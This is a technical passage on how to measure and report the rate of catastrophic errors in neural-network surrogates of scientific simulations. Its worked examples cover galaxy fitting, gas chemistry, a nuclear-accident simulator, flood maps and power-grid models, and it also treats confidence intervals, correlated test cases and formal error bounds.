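Mathews and colleagues went further and measured the error in the conclusions users draw from a surrogate. They trained networks to predict a galaxy's brightness through 137 filters from 18 physical properties, such as its mass and dust content. Astronomers use such a model in reverse, trying about 1.8 million sets of properties to find those that match an observed galaxy. Brightness errors of only around 5% can make the inferred properties badly wrong, because quite different sets of properties can produce similar brightnesses. Mathews and colleagues therefore counted an error as catastrophic if it shifted an inferred property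 by more than three standard deviations.

Some failures counted this way are not caused by the surrogate. Random scatter alone should produce a discrepancy of at least three standard deviations about once in 370 cases, or about 33 times in the 12,319 galaxies they fitted. They fitted every galaxy twice with their largest network to see how often two runs of the same fitting procedure disagreed. For most properties, catastrophic outliers did not become significantly more common once a network's errors were smaller than the observational errors.

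Measuring errors in the fitted results requires a lot of computation. Each fit took about 30 minutes of processor time with a surrogate and 20 hours with the original model, so only 1,000 of the galaxies were also fitted with the original. Errors in the surrogate's direct output are far easier to measure, but the researcher then has to judge how large an error would change the conclusion.

### Choosing the tolerance

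A fixed physical limit is the easiest tolerance to interpret. An engineer may know that a temperature error of 100 kelvin would change a decision, or that a flood map is useless if a depth is wrong by half a metre. Because the limit is the same for every surrogate, their failure rates can be compared. But a defensible limit is hard to find for many of the species in a chemical network, because nobody knows how large an error would harm the simulation.

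A relative tolerance is more practical for quantities that vary over many powers of ten. Ono and Sugimura counted how many of their surrogate's predictions had relative errors below 5% and below 10%, using test sets of 512,000 randomly sampled states. Each table cell gives the percentage within 5%, then the percentage within 10%. The rows are ranges of gas density, in hydrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre.

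| Density | Temperature | H | H₂ | e⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | H₂⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10⁴ | 97 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 97 | 97 / 99 | 96 / 99 | 66 / 86 | 52 / 74 |
| 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 84 / 91 | 91 / 97 | 90 / 97 | 64 / 87 | 48 / 74 |
| 10⁸ to 10¹² | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 91 / 96 | 87 / 95 | 84 / 94 | 72 / 90 | 49 / 74 |
| 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 100 / 100 | 97 / 99 | 94 / 99 | 91 / 97 | 91 / 97 | 77 / 93 | 49 / 75 |
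| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ | 100 / 100 | 92 / 98 | 95 / 100 | 72 / 87 | 74 / 88 | 68 / 86 | 53 / 78 |

Their summary that over 90% of predictions are within 10% for everything except H₂⁺ is slightly overstated. For H⁻, the share is 86% or 87% in three of the five density ranges, and for free electrons and H⁺ it is just under 90% in the densest gas. The results also depend strongly on the tolerance. In the thinnest gas, raising the tolerance from 5% to 10% increases the error-free frequency for H⁻ from 66% to 86%.

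Errors matter more for some quantities in the table than for others. Temperature sets the gas pressure, and its error is within 10% in at least 99% of cases everywhere. Ono and Sugimura consider the poor results for H₂⁺ harmless because its abundance is typically below 10⁻¹⁰. Counting errors above 10% as catastrophic would therefore be unreasonable for H₂⁺ but perhaps not for temperature. A surrogate with several outputs may need a separate tolerance for each.

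If no one can say which errors would be harmful, a researcher can count a case as a failure when the surrogate does worse than a trivial prediction, such as the average of the reference values. With the average as the baseline, a case fails when its R² is below zero. This test requires no knowledge of the application, and few people would defend a model that fails it. But it is lenient, because a prediction can beat the average and still be useless. The error size needed to fail also differs between cases, and when the reference values hardly vary, even a small error can make R² negative.

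### Why a model's own percentile cannot serve as a common tolerance

In their test of error detection, Janssen and colleagues set the tolerance at the 99th percentile of each surrogate's errors on each dataset and called any prediction with a larger error catastrophic. This makes 1% of every surrogate's predictions catastrophic, so the error-free frequency is always 99%. If all of a surrogate's errors became ten times larger, its tolerance would also become ten times larger and the frequency would not change.

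The tolerances on the plain molecular-cloud dataset show how much this definition can conceal.

| Network | Tolerance (its own 99th percentile) | As a factor | Error-free frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiONet | 0.326 dex | 2.1 | 99% |
| FullyConnected | 0.384 dex | 2.4 | 99% |
| LatentNeuralODE | 4.55 dex | 35,000 | 99% |
| LatentPoly | 4.70 dex | 50,000 | 99% |

An error by a factor of three is catastrophic for MultiONet, while an error by a factor of 30,000 is acceptable for LatentPoly.

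The networks differ clearly at a common tolerance of 0.3 dex, or a factor of two. LatentNeuralODE has a median relative error of 100%, so at least half of its predictions are wrong by a factor of two or more, and its error-free frequency is about 50% at best. MultiONet's error-free frequency is between 89% and 99%. The lower bound follows from Markov's inequality and the network's mean error of 0.034 dex, and the upper bound from the 99th percentile of its error, which is just above 0.3 dex.

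The definition suits the purpose for which Janssen and colleagues chose it, which was to test how well a surrogate's estimate of its own uncertainty identifies its worst predictions. For that test, it helps if every surrogate has the same share of bad predictions to find. They found much the same pattern when they repeated the test with the 90th percentile. But finding the catastrophic errors means something different in practice for each network, because finding all of LatentPoly's would still leave a great many predictions wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands.

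A percentile can set the tolerance if its value stays fixed across surrogates. A researcher could take the 99th-percentile error of one established surrogate, say 0.384 dex, and apply it to every competitor. The threshold would still be arbitrary, but a competitor with smaller errors would get a higher error-free frequency. Janssen and colleagues call the 99th percentile a pragmatic choice and say that the application's requirements should ideally determine the threshold.

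### Choosing what to count as one case

A case can be a single output value, all the outputs of one call to the surrogate, one time step of a simulation, or a whole run. The same errors can give very different frequencies depending on this choice.

For example, a surrogate that predicts ten quantities per step makes 100,000 predictions over 100 runs of 100 steps each. If 100 of those predictions are catastrophic errors, there could be one in every run, or all 100 could fall in a single run where all ten quantities are catastrophically wrong for ten steps.

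| Unit | Number of cases | Frequency with one error per run | Frequency with all errors in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output value | 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Time step | 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Run | 100 | 0% | 99.0% |

Both surrogates have the same catastrophic-error frequency per output value, but if one bad value can ruin a simulation, the first ruins every run and the second ruins one in a hundred.

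A frequency per output does put limits on the frequency per call. If output $j$ fails in a share $p_j$ of calls, then

$$1 - \sum_j p_j \;\le\; F_{\text{call}} \;\le\; 1 - \max_j p_j.$$

The lower limit applies when no two outputs fail in the same call, and the upper limit when every failure occurs in a call where the worst output also fails. In the densest gas in Ono and Sugimura's table, between 37% and 78% of calls have all seven quantities within 10%. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 50%. The actual figure is probably somewhat higher, because free electrons and H⁺ have almost identical abundances in this gas and are likely to fail together. Leaving out H₂⁺ raises the range to 59–86%.

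This also addresses Lee and Kim's concern about networks with several outputs. A researcher can report the share of calls in which each output passes, along with the share in which all the important outputs pass. The combined share can't be calculated from the separate ones, so the researcher has to count it directly from the test results.

The gap widens as a case includes more values. Each of Janssen and colleagues' molecular-cloud trajectories has 38 quantities at 100 times, or 3,800 values. If 99% of all values are free of catastrophic errors, each trajectory has an average of 38 catastrophic values, and the share of trajectories with none could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

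For maps too, the error-free frequency depends on whether it is counted per pixel or per event. Mirhoseini (2026), in *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation*, tested a flood surrogate on about 240 events near Chicago, each a map of 256 by 256 pixels. The mean absolute error was about 0.005 metres, but the largest error in a map reached about 0.4 metres. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, Markov's inequality implies that at least 95% of pixels pass, and the true share may be much higher. In most years, at least half of the events had no error above that tolerance, so the per-event frequency in those years could be as low as 50%. Mirhoseini also warns that dry or shallow pixels can dominate the averages. These pixels would raise the per-pixel frequency too, because it is easy to predict no water on high ground.

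The right unit for counting catastrophic errors depends on how the surrogate's output affects the user. The unit is the call for single queries, and the run for a host simulation that one bad value can crash. The researcher has to state the run's length, because longer runs have more chances to fail. Individual time steps are harder to interpret in a rollout, where a thousand failed steps may all result from one mistake.

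### A surrogate for nuclear accidents

Jeong and colleagues count failures per run. Their surrogate replaces MAAP, a program that simulates severe accidents in nuclear power plants. They used 11,000 MAAP simulations of a total loss of component cooling water in a reactor design called OPR1000, and kept 1,100 of them for testing. Each simulation covers 72 hours, and the simulations differ in which safety systems work and when operators take emergency measures.

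The surrogate is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes the ten previous states of the plant and predicts ten pressures, temperatures and water levels 15 minutes later. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, so after ten steps it works entirely from its own output. A full test run contains 279 predicted states.

For each run, Jeong and colleagues calculate

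$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t\sum_d (y_{t,d}-\hat{y}_{t,d})^2}{\sum_t\sum_d (y_{t,d}-\bar{y}_d)^2},$$

where $y_{t,d}$ is MAAP's value for quantity $d$ at step $t$, $\hat{y}_{t,d}$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}_d$ is the average of MAAP's values over that run. All quantities are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A run fails if R² is below zero, meaning that a flat line at each quantity's average would have had a smaller total squared error. (Nobody could draw that line in advance, since it requires the true averages for the run.)

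The researchers trained the network four times with different random seeds, which determine its initial settings and the order of the training data.

| Seed | MAE | Median R² | Failed runs (of 1,100) | Error-free frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0257 | 0.938 | 35 | 96.8% |
| 42 | 0.0270 | 0.952 | 53 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 0.0247 | 0.948 | 30 | 97.3% |
| 2 | 0.0262 | 0.950 | 51 | 95.4% |
| Average | 0.0259 | 0.947 | 42 | 96.2% |

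The typical run is good, with a median R² of 0.947, but 3.8% of runs fail. The median is also a poor way to judge which of the four networks is safest, since the network with the highest median has the most failures. Ranking the networks by MAE gives the same order as ranking them by number of failures, but the differences in MAE are smaller. Between the best and the worst network, the MAE rises by 9% and the number of failures by 77%.

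In the same study, with hourly steps, a network that used the previous 30 states had a lower MAE than one that used ten (0.0129 against 0.0170) but failed more often (4.1% of runs against 1.4%). The definition of failure may partly explain this. The 30-state network starts with 30 hourly states of true data, so its forecast begins after the abrupt changes typical of the first 20 hours. The same error gives a lower R² in a calmer period.

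Changing the training method also affected typical and failed runs differently. Jeong and colleagues first trained the network only on true past states, then tried scheduled sampling, in which the network sometimes receives its own latest prediction during training. The failure rate fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, and the MAE fell by 38%. But the share of nearly perfect runs, with an R² of at least 0.99, also fell, from 23.0% to 18.9%. The two versions also differed in some other training settings, so scheduled sampling may not explain all of these changes.

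The 3.8% applies only if the surrogate is given the times when each safety system and emergency measure starts and stops. Jeong and colleagues took these times from the MAAP simulations, including those for systems that start automatically when the plant reaches a certain state. In a test of the earlier version, they froze these inputs at their initial values, and the median R² dropped to −4.68. A user without a MAAP run can expect many more failures.

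R² is also a poor measure of the error in any one quantity. If all ten quantities vary equally and the surrogate predicts nine of them perfectly, the run's R² falls below zero only if the typical error in the tenth is more than three times that quantity's standard deviation. A user who cares about one temperature needs a more specific test.

Jeong and colleagues provide one, based on the core-exit temperature, which is the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the reactor core. A run violates their engineering criterion in any of these cases:

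- The predicted peak temperature differs from MAAP's by more than 100 kelvin.
- Both temperatures reach 1,477 kelvin, but more than 60 minutes apart.
- Only one of them reaches 1,477 kelvin.

They applied this criterion to 550 of the test runs, using the network with seed 0. The network failed in 117 runs (21.3%). Under the R² criterion, it failed in 18 of the same 550 runs (3.3%). The error-free frequency for the same predictions is therefore 78.7% under the first criterion and 96.7% under the R² criterion.

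At least 99 of the 117 engineering failures had an R² of zero or more. Conversely, the run with the lowest R², −1.795, had a peak temperature only 39.4 kelvin from MAAP's. The researchers' rule for sending doubtful runs back to MAAP removed every R² failure in this set, but some of the runs it accepted still violated the engineering criterion.

The 21.3% figure is the closer of the two to what an accident analyst would want to know, because it concerns a temperature and a time that could affect decisions. It does not measure danger to a plant, though, because Jeong and colleagues describe the 100-kelvin and 60-minute limits as tolerances for their study, not as validated operating limits.

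### Percentile, maximum and mean of the worst cases

Three other measures describe rare, large errors. The percentile and the maximum have already appeared. The third is the mean of the worst cases, which financial analysts call expected shortfall. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the errors from largest to smallest and averages the first $k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|e|_{(i)}.$$

Mirhoseini included this average over the worst pixels of each map in the flood surrogate's training objective. The surrogate had much smaller maximum errors than the simpler model it builds on, but Mirhoseini did not test how much this term contributed to the reduction.

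Four made-up surrogates show how the measures differ. Each makes 1,000 predictions, and all its ordinary errors are 0.05 dex. Surrogate C also has five errors of 1 dex, D has five of 4 dex, E has 20 of 0.6 dex, and F has one of 4 dex.

| Measure | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free frequency at 0.5 dex | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 99th-percentile error | 0.05 dex | 0.05 dex | 0.60 dex | 0.05 dex |
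| Maximum error | 1.00 dex | 4.00 dex | 0.60 dex | 4.00 dex |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.53 dex | 2.03 dex | 0.60 dex | 0.45 dex |

The error-free frequency reflects how many failures occur but not how large they are. C and D have the same frequency, although C's failures are off by a factor of 10 and D's by a factor of 10,000. The frequency can also change abruptly with the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.7 dex, E would go from the worst of the four to the best, with a frequency of 100%.

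The main advantage of the 99th percentile is that it needs no tolerance, but it depends only on the error at one point in the ranking. C, D and F all have a 99th percentile of 0.05 dex because their failures make up less than 1% of predictions. For a surrogate that a simulation calls billions of times, even the 99.99th percentile leaves out many errors.

The maximum error shows how bad a failure can be, but not how often failures happen. It is the same for D and F, although D fails five times as often. Adding test cases can raise it but never lower it. Janssen and colleagues found that it seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the type of network, which makes it a weak basis for choosing between surrogates. The maximum within each run or map is more useful, because researchers can then count the runs or maps whose maximum exceeds a tolerance.

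The mean of the worst cases reflects both the number of failures and their size, so it separates C from D. But because it combines the two into one number, C and F have similar values (0.53 and 0.45 dex), although C has several moderate failures and F has one enormous one. A user who can tolerate an error of a factor of 10 but not 10,000 would choose C, while a user who finds both equally unacceptable would choose F. The researcher also has to decide how many cases to average, which is as arbitrary as choosing a percentile.

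If there is a defensible tolerance, the error-free frequency is the most direct metric because it shows how often the surrogate fails. It is best reported with a measure of severity, such as the mean error among the failures, which is 1 dex for C and 4 dex for D.

### When no tolerance is agreed

Researchers who cannot agree on a tolerance can avoid choosing one by plotting the exceedance curve. For every error size $t$, it gives the share of cases with a larger error:

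$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{|e_i| > t\} = 1 - F(t).$$

Readers can look up the failure rate for whatever tolerance suits their own application. The other measures follow from the same curve. The 99th percentile is the point where it falls to 1%, and the maximum is the point where it reaches zero. The mean absolute error is the area under it:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt.$$

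Surrogate B's curve stays at 100% up to 0.01 dex, then drops to 0.01% and stays there up to 1 dex. The first part contributes an area of 0.01 and the tail only about 0.0001. The tail would be invisible on linear axes, so both axes should be logarithmic.

If one surrogate's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is the better choice because it fails less often at every tolerance. If the curves cross, the better surrogate depends on the tolerance, which a failure rate at a single tolerance can't show. In the tests by Janssen and colleagues on the plain molecular-cloud data, the curves of FullyConnected and MultiONet cross. MultiONet fails less often at a tolerance of 0.384 dex, but at 5 dex only MultiONet fails.

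Reporting even a few points on the curve is useful. For the nuclear-accident surrogate with seed 0, Jeong and colleagues report that 3.2% of runs have an R² below 0, 6.1% below 0.5 and 10% below 0.652. (A lower R² means a worse fit, so the curve counts runs below each value.) A reader who considers a limit of 0 too lenient can see that a limit of 0.5 would roughly double the failure rate.

With the curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but still has to choose the error measure, the unit and the test cases. A curve for single outputs can look excellent even when most runs contain a failure, so for a surrogate that will run inside a simulation, a curve of the largest error in each run is more informative than one that pools every output value.

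## How many test cases a failure rate needs

A measured failure rate is uncertain for three reasons. The test covers only a sample of cases, and another sample would give a somewhat different count. Retraining the surrogate from another random seed could change how often it fails. The simulation may also give the surrogate inputs unlike those in the test. Adding test cases reduces only the sampling uncertainty, and when failures are very rare, reducing it enough takes more cases than anyone can run.

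### The interval around a measured rate

Suppose a surrogate fails on $k$ of $n$ test cases, so its measured failure rate is $\hat p = k/n$. If the cases are independent and each has the same chance of failing, $k$ has a binomial distribution. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true failure rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The textbook Wald interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for rare failures. If a test of only ten cases finds no failures, the interval shrinks to the single value zero, which would mean that the surrogate never fails. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the share of Wald intervals containing the true rate is erratic, and that the usual textbook rules for when the formula is safe are unreliable. For small samples, they recommend either the Wilson interval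 or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

The Wilson interval contains every failure rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the measured one, with the standard deviation calculated from the candidate rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Jeong and colleagues' nuclear-accident surrogate failed on an average of 42 runs out of 1,100. For a single network with that count, the observed failure rate $\hat p$ is 3.82%, and the interval is centred on 3.98% with a half-width of 1.14 percentage points. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 5.1%.

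A user who only wants to know how bad the rate could be needs an upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a test would have just a 5% chance of finding $k$ failures or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For 42 failures in 1,100 runs, the upper confidence limit is 4.9%. This method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Its intervals contain the true failure rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, but they are longer than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra length and for the number of extra cases needed to offset it.

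The relative precision of a small failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. With $k$ failures, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate, or about 15% for 42 failures. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 failures, which requires about 2,600 runs at a failure rate of 3.8% and a million at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

### When the test finds no failures

With no failures, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

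$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a surrogate fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a researcher needs about 30,000 independent test cases without a failure. This is 3 divided by the failure rate, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). Each failure during testing raises the number of cases needed.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
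|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The researcher has to choose the number of cases before testing starts, because extending the test after every failure until the bound looks acceptable gives a bad surrogate several chances to pass.

A good surrogate can also fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good surrogate, but it takes more runs of the reference solver.

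Jeong and colleagues report no failures, meaning no negative R², among the 202 runs that passed their screening rule. This gives an upper bound of 1.47% on the failure rate for such runs. They call the bound nominal because they chose the rule using the same scenarios.

### From a rate per call to a whole simulation

The expected number of failures in a simulation is the number of calls $N$ multiplied by the failure rate per call $p$, whether or not the failures are independent. Ono and Sugimura's test sets contained 512,000 states each. If a surrogate made no catastrophic errors on a test set of that size, the upper bound on $p$ would be about 6 failures per million calls. A simulation with ten billion calls could still produce about 60,000 failures.

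The chance of a run with no failures does depend on independence. For independent failures it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

At a rate of one in a billion, a simulation with ten billion calls has ten expected failures and, if failures are independent, a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of having none. Suppose instead that failures come in bursts of 1,000, because a whole patch of gas enters a condition that the surrogate handles badly. The expected number of failures is still ten, but runs now average 0.01 bursts each. About 99% of runs have no failures, and the remaining 1% have a thousand or more. If one failure ruins a run, a surrogate that fails in bursts is far more useful than one that fails independently at the same rate.

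Without assuming anything about how failures depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure in a run can be as low as $p$ or as high as $Np$ (or 100%, if $Np$ is above one). That range is usually too wide to be useful, so a researcher who cares about whole runs should count failures per run.

Calculating the rate per run from tests of single calls is also impractical when the runs are long. A run of ten billion independent calls has a 95% chance of containing no failure only if the failure rate per call is below about 5 in a trillion. Showing this would take almost 600 billion failure-free test cases, which would need nearly 60 times as many solver calls as the simulation would make without a surrogate.

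### Why neighbouring cells are not independent cases

A single snapshot of a simulation with a million cells provides far fewer than a million independent test cases. Neighbouring cells contain gas of almost the same density, temperature and composition, so a surrogate that fails in one will probably fail in the others. Successive time steps have the same problem, because most cells change little from one step to the next.

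The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise failure rate. If the cases form clumps of $m$ cells each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same clump. It is 0 if the cells fail independently, and 1 if each clump passes or fails as a whole. Take a million cells in 1,000 clumps of 1,000 cells, with a correlation of 0.5. The denominator is about 500, so the snapshot is worth about 2,000 independent cases. If the surrogate makes no catastrophic errors in it, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%, not the 0.0003% that a million independent cases would give.

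A common approximation treats $n$ successive steps in one cell as $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ independent steps, where $r$ is the correlation between consecutive steps. It assumes that the correlation decays steadily over longer gaps. With $r = 0.99$, ten thousand steps count as about 50 independent ones.

These formulas use the correlation between failures, which a researcher cannot estimate from a test with no failures. A cautious choice is to count each simulation as one case, as Jeong and colleagues do when they calculate intervals over whole accident scenarios. Their 1,100 runs contain about 307,000 predicted states. Treating those states as independent tests would give a 3.8% failure rate among them an interval of about 3.75% to 3.89%, which is about 17 times too narrow if each run passes or fails as a whole.

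Dependence between training and test cases makes the measured failure rate itself too low. If a researcher cuts simulations into overlapping windows and splits them at random between training and testing, nearly identical windows end up in both sets. Jeong and colleagues split their training and validation windows this way, but they kept the 1,100 test scenarios separate, so the problem does not affect their failure rates.

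### How much the training seed matters

Jeong and colleagues trained four networks from different seeds and tested them on the same 1,100 scenarios. The best network failed on 30 (Wilson interval 1.9% to 3.9%) and the worst on 53 (3.7% to 6.2%). If all four had the same true failure rate, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 6 or less by chance alone. Their actual standard deviation is 11, so some networks are probably worse than others.

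Variation between seeds is part of the uncertainty in a failure rate if the claim is about a training method, or if users will train their own copies. A user who has one trained network and will never retrain it can ignore the other seeds and test that network thoroughly. Four networks are too few to estimate this variation precisely. If failure rates are roughly Gaussian across seeds, the four counts put the rate of a fifth network anywhere between about 0% and 7.5%.

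A failure rate from a single seed can be misleading, as an earlier version of the same surrogate shows. The network that Jeong and colleagues had kept from their original training method failed in 9.7% of runs. They trained four more networks with that method, and these failed in 11.2% to 17.2% of runs. The Wilson interval for the original network is about 8% to 12%, well below the highest of these rates.

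### Test inputs and the inputs met in use

A failure rate applies only to the distribution that the test cases came from. Janssen and colleagues spread their starting states evenly, which is sensible for training, but the resulting failure rate may not match the rate in a real simulation. It will be too high if the surrogate fails mainly in combinations of conditions that real gas rarely reaches, and too low if the simulation spends most of its time in a small region where the surrogate often fails.

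A surrogate for spacecraft re-entry has the same problem with only two varying inputs. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating hypersonic reentry simulations using deep learning-based hybridization (with guarantees)*, trained a network to calculate the chemical composition of air heated by the shock wave in front of an object. They took the ranges of density and energy from a simulation without chemistry, which puts the shock in a different place and overestimates the pressure on the object. They then sampled the two independently, with density spread evenly and energy spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a real flow, the shock raises both together, and the air ahead of it is all in one state. The test therefore gives a lot of weight to combinations that the simulation may rarely need.

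Novello and colleagues used their 20,000 test points to choose among 3,000 network configurations. Those points can no longer give an unbiased failure rate for the selected configuration, because it may have been selected partly for doing unusually well on them. An unbiased estimate requires new points that were not used in the selection.

Reweighting the test cases to match real use can correct a mismatch between the two, but it makes the failure rate less precise. In the earlier example, where shocked gas accounts for 100 of the 1,000 test cases but 30% of real calls, the weighted failure rate of 2.8% has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. About 360 cases drawn directly from the simulation would have given the same precision. The result depends mostly on the 100 shocked cases, so adding more unshocked cases would barely help.

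The weights are also hard to calculate when there are many inputs. With two inputs, a researcher can divide their ranges into boxes and compare how many test cases and simulation calls fall into each box. Janssen and colleagues' largest dataset has 39 dimensions, and cutting each dimension in half gives more than 500 billion boxes. The researcher therefore has to weight by a few quantities, such as density and temperature, and assume the others matter little. Drawing the test cases from short runs of the real simulation avoids the need for weights, but short runs may not reach the conditions that a longer run would.

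### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling uses the same weights, but the researcher first decides where to put the test cases. It draws extra cases from conditions where failures seem likely, then gives each a lower weight to compensate:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{|e_i| > \tau\},$$

where $p(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, $q(x)$ is how often the test draws it, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

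Suppose that 0.1% of a simulation's calls involve shocked gas and that a surrogate fails on 10% of these and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating this to within 10% takes about a million cases drawn at random from the simulation, but only about 900 if they all come from shocked gas. Importance sampling of this kind is good at measuring a known weakness, but it gives the correct overall rate only if we know how common shocked gas is and there are no failures elsewhere. If the surrogate also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the remaining calls, the true rate is twice the estimate, and the test would not detect the extra failures. Ruling them out at that rate takes another 30,000 cases from the rest of the gas, with no failures among them.

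An extreme-value fit extrapolates from the large errors in the test to larger ones that it did not contain. The researcher picks a high error $u$, such as the 99th percentile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the errors beyond it:

$$P(|e| > t) = P(|e| > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, and a negative one gives a tail that ends at a maximum error. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

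The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. The most accurate network on Janssen and colleagues' primordial data had a 99th-percentile error of 0.693 dex. With a scale of 0.3 dex, chosen only for illustration, the predicted share of errors above 2 dex is about 1 in 8,000 for an exponential tail ($\xi = 0$), 1 in 2,300 if $\xi$ is 0.2, and 1 in 3 million if $\xi$ is −0.2. With this scale, a $\xi$ of −0.2 would also make errors above 2.2 dex impossible, which is inconsistent with the network's largest error of 3.47 dex. The other two shapes would be harder to tell apart, because a test of 10,000 independent predictions gives only 100 errors above the 99th percentile to fit.

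The method also assumes that the largest errors follow the same pattern as other large errors. Surrogate B violates this assumption because it is off by 0.01 dex except for rare errors of 1 dex. If the test contains none of the rare errors, no fit to the others can predict them.

A deliberate search changes an input step by step to increase the surrogate's error, running the reference solver to check each new candidate. It can find a failure that random sampling would almost never hit, and the researcher can then study its cause or add similar cases to the training data. But a search gives no failure rate, because it does not measure how often such inputs occur. It may also settle on an input that is only the worst among similar inputs, so a large error may exist even if the search does not find one. The researcher has to restrict the search to physically possible inputs, or it may return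 states that no simulation could reach.

### Formal limits on the worst error

A formal bound is a limit that holds for every input in a stated range. Some of the most developed examples for surrogates come from electricity grids, where neural networks learn power flow, the relation between the voltages in a grid and the power moving through it.

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, bounded the difference between a network's prediction and the true equations. Their networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so each network is made of linear pieces. The power-flow equations are quadratic in the voltages. Finding the largest error is therefore an optimisation problem with a known form:

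$$\max_{x}\;\bigl[f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the true equation, $\hat f$ is the network and $x$ ranges over all permitted voltages. (A second problem with the sign reversed covers overestimates.) Solving this exactly is usually too slow. They instead relaxed it into an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large as the true one, then added constraints in stages to bring that maximum down. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, only a looser one.

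Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared their bounds with those that Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, reached in the same time. For errors in active power (the part of the power that does useful work), their bounds were on average ten times tighter on a grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). On a 200-bus grid they were about 950 times tighter, but each bound took an average of 38 minutes, and the neural network for that grid has 1,090 outputs. The neural networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 25 to 100 units. The researchers expected their method to be impractical for much larger problems, and they did not assess whether the bounds were small enough for practical use.

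Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended formal bounds to grids with 793 buses. Their networks predict the cheapest way to meet demand while keeping generators, voltages and lines within their limits. The team bounded how far a prediction could break those limits by enclosing each nonlinear step of the calculation between straight lines and carrying the resulting ranges through to the output. Where the ranges were too wide, they split the problem into smaller parts and tried again.

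They compared these bounds with the worst violations in 5,000 random test cases. The table gives violations of the generators' active-power limits by the networks that predict voltages. The unit is pu ("per unit"), a multiple of a fixed base value.

| Grid | Worst in test, ordinary training | Formal bound, ordinary training | Worst in test, bound-aware training | Formal bound, bound-aware training |
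|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the formal bound. With ordinary training, the gap is so wide that the bound has little practical value. On the usual base of 100 megawatts, the bound of 68.89 pu is more than five times the total demand of the 57-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the gap to loose approximations and to time limits of 100 to 300 seconds, which stopped the search before it converged.

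Bound-aware training adds the formal bound to the network's training loss. This made the bound 94 times smaller on the 57-bus grid and about 820 times smaller on the 793-bus grid, but the worst violation found in testing stayed about the same or rose. Part of the improvement in the bound may therefore come from the new networks being easier to analyse rather than behaving better.

A prediction can respect every limit and still be far from the reference solution, so a small violation does not imply a small error. On the 793-bus grid, bound-aware training lowered the network's accuracy in matching active-power demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%.

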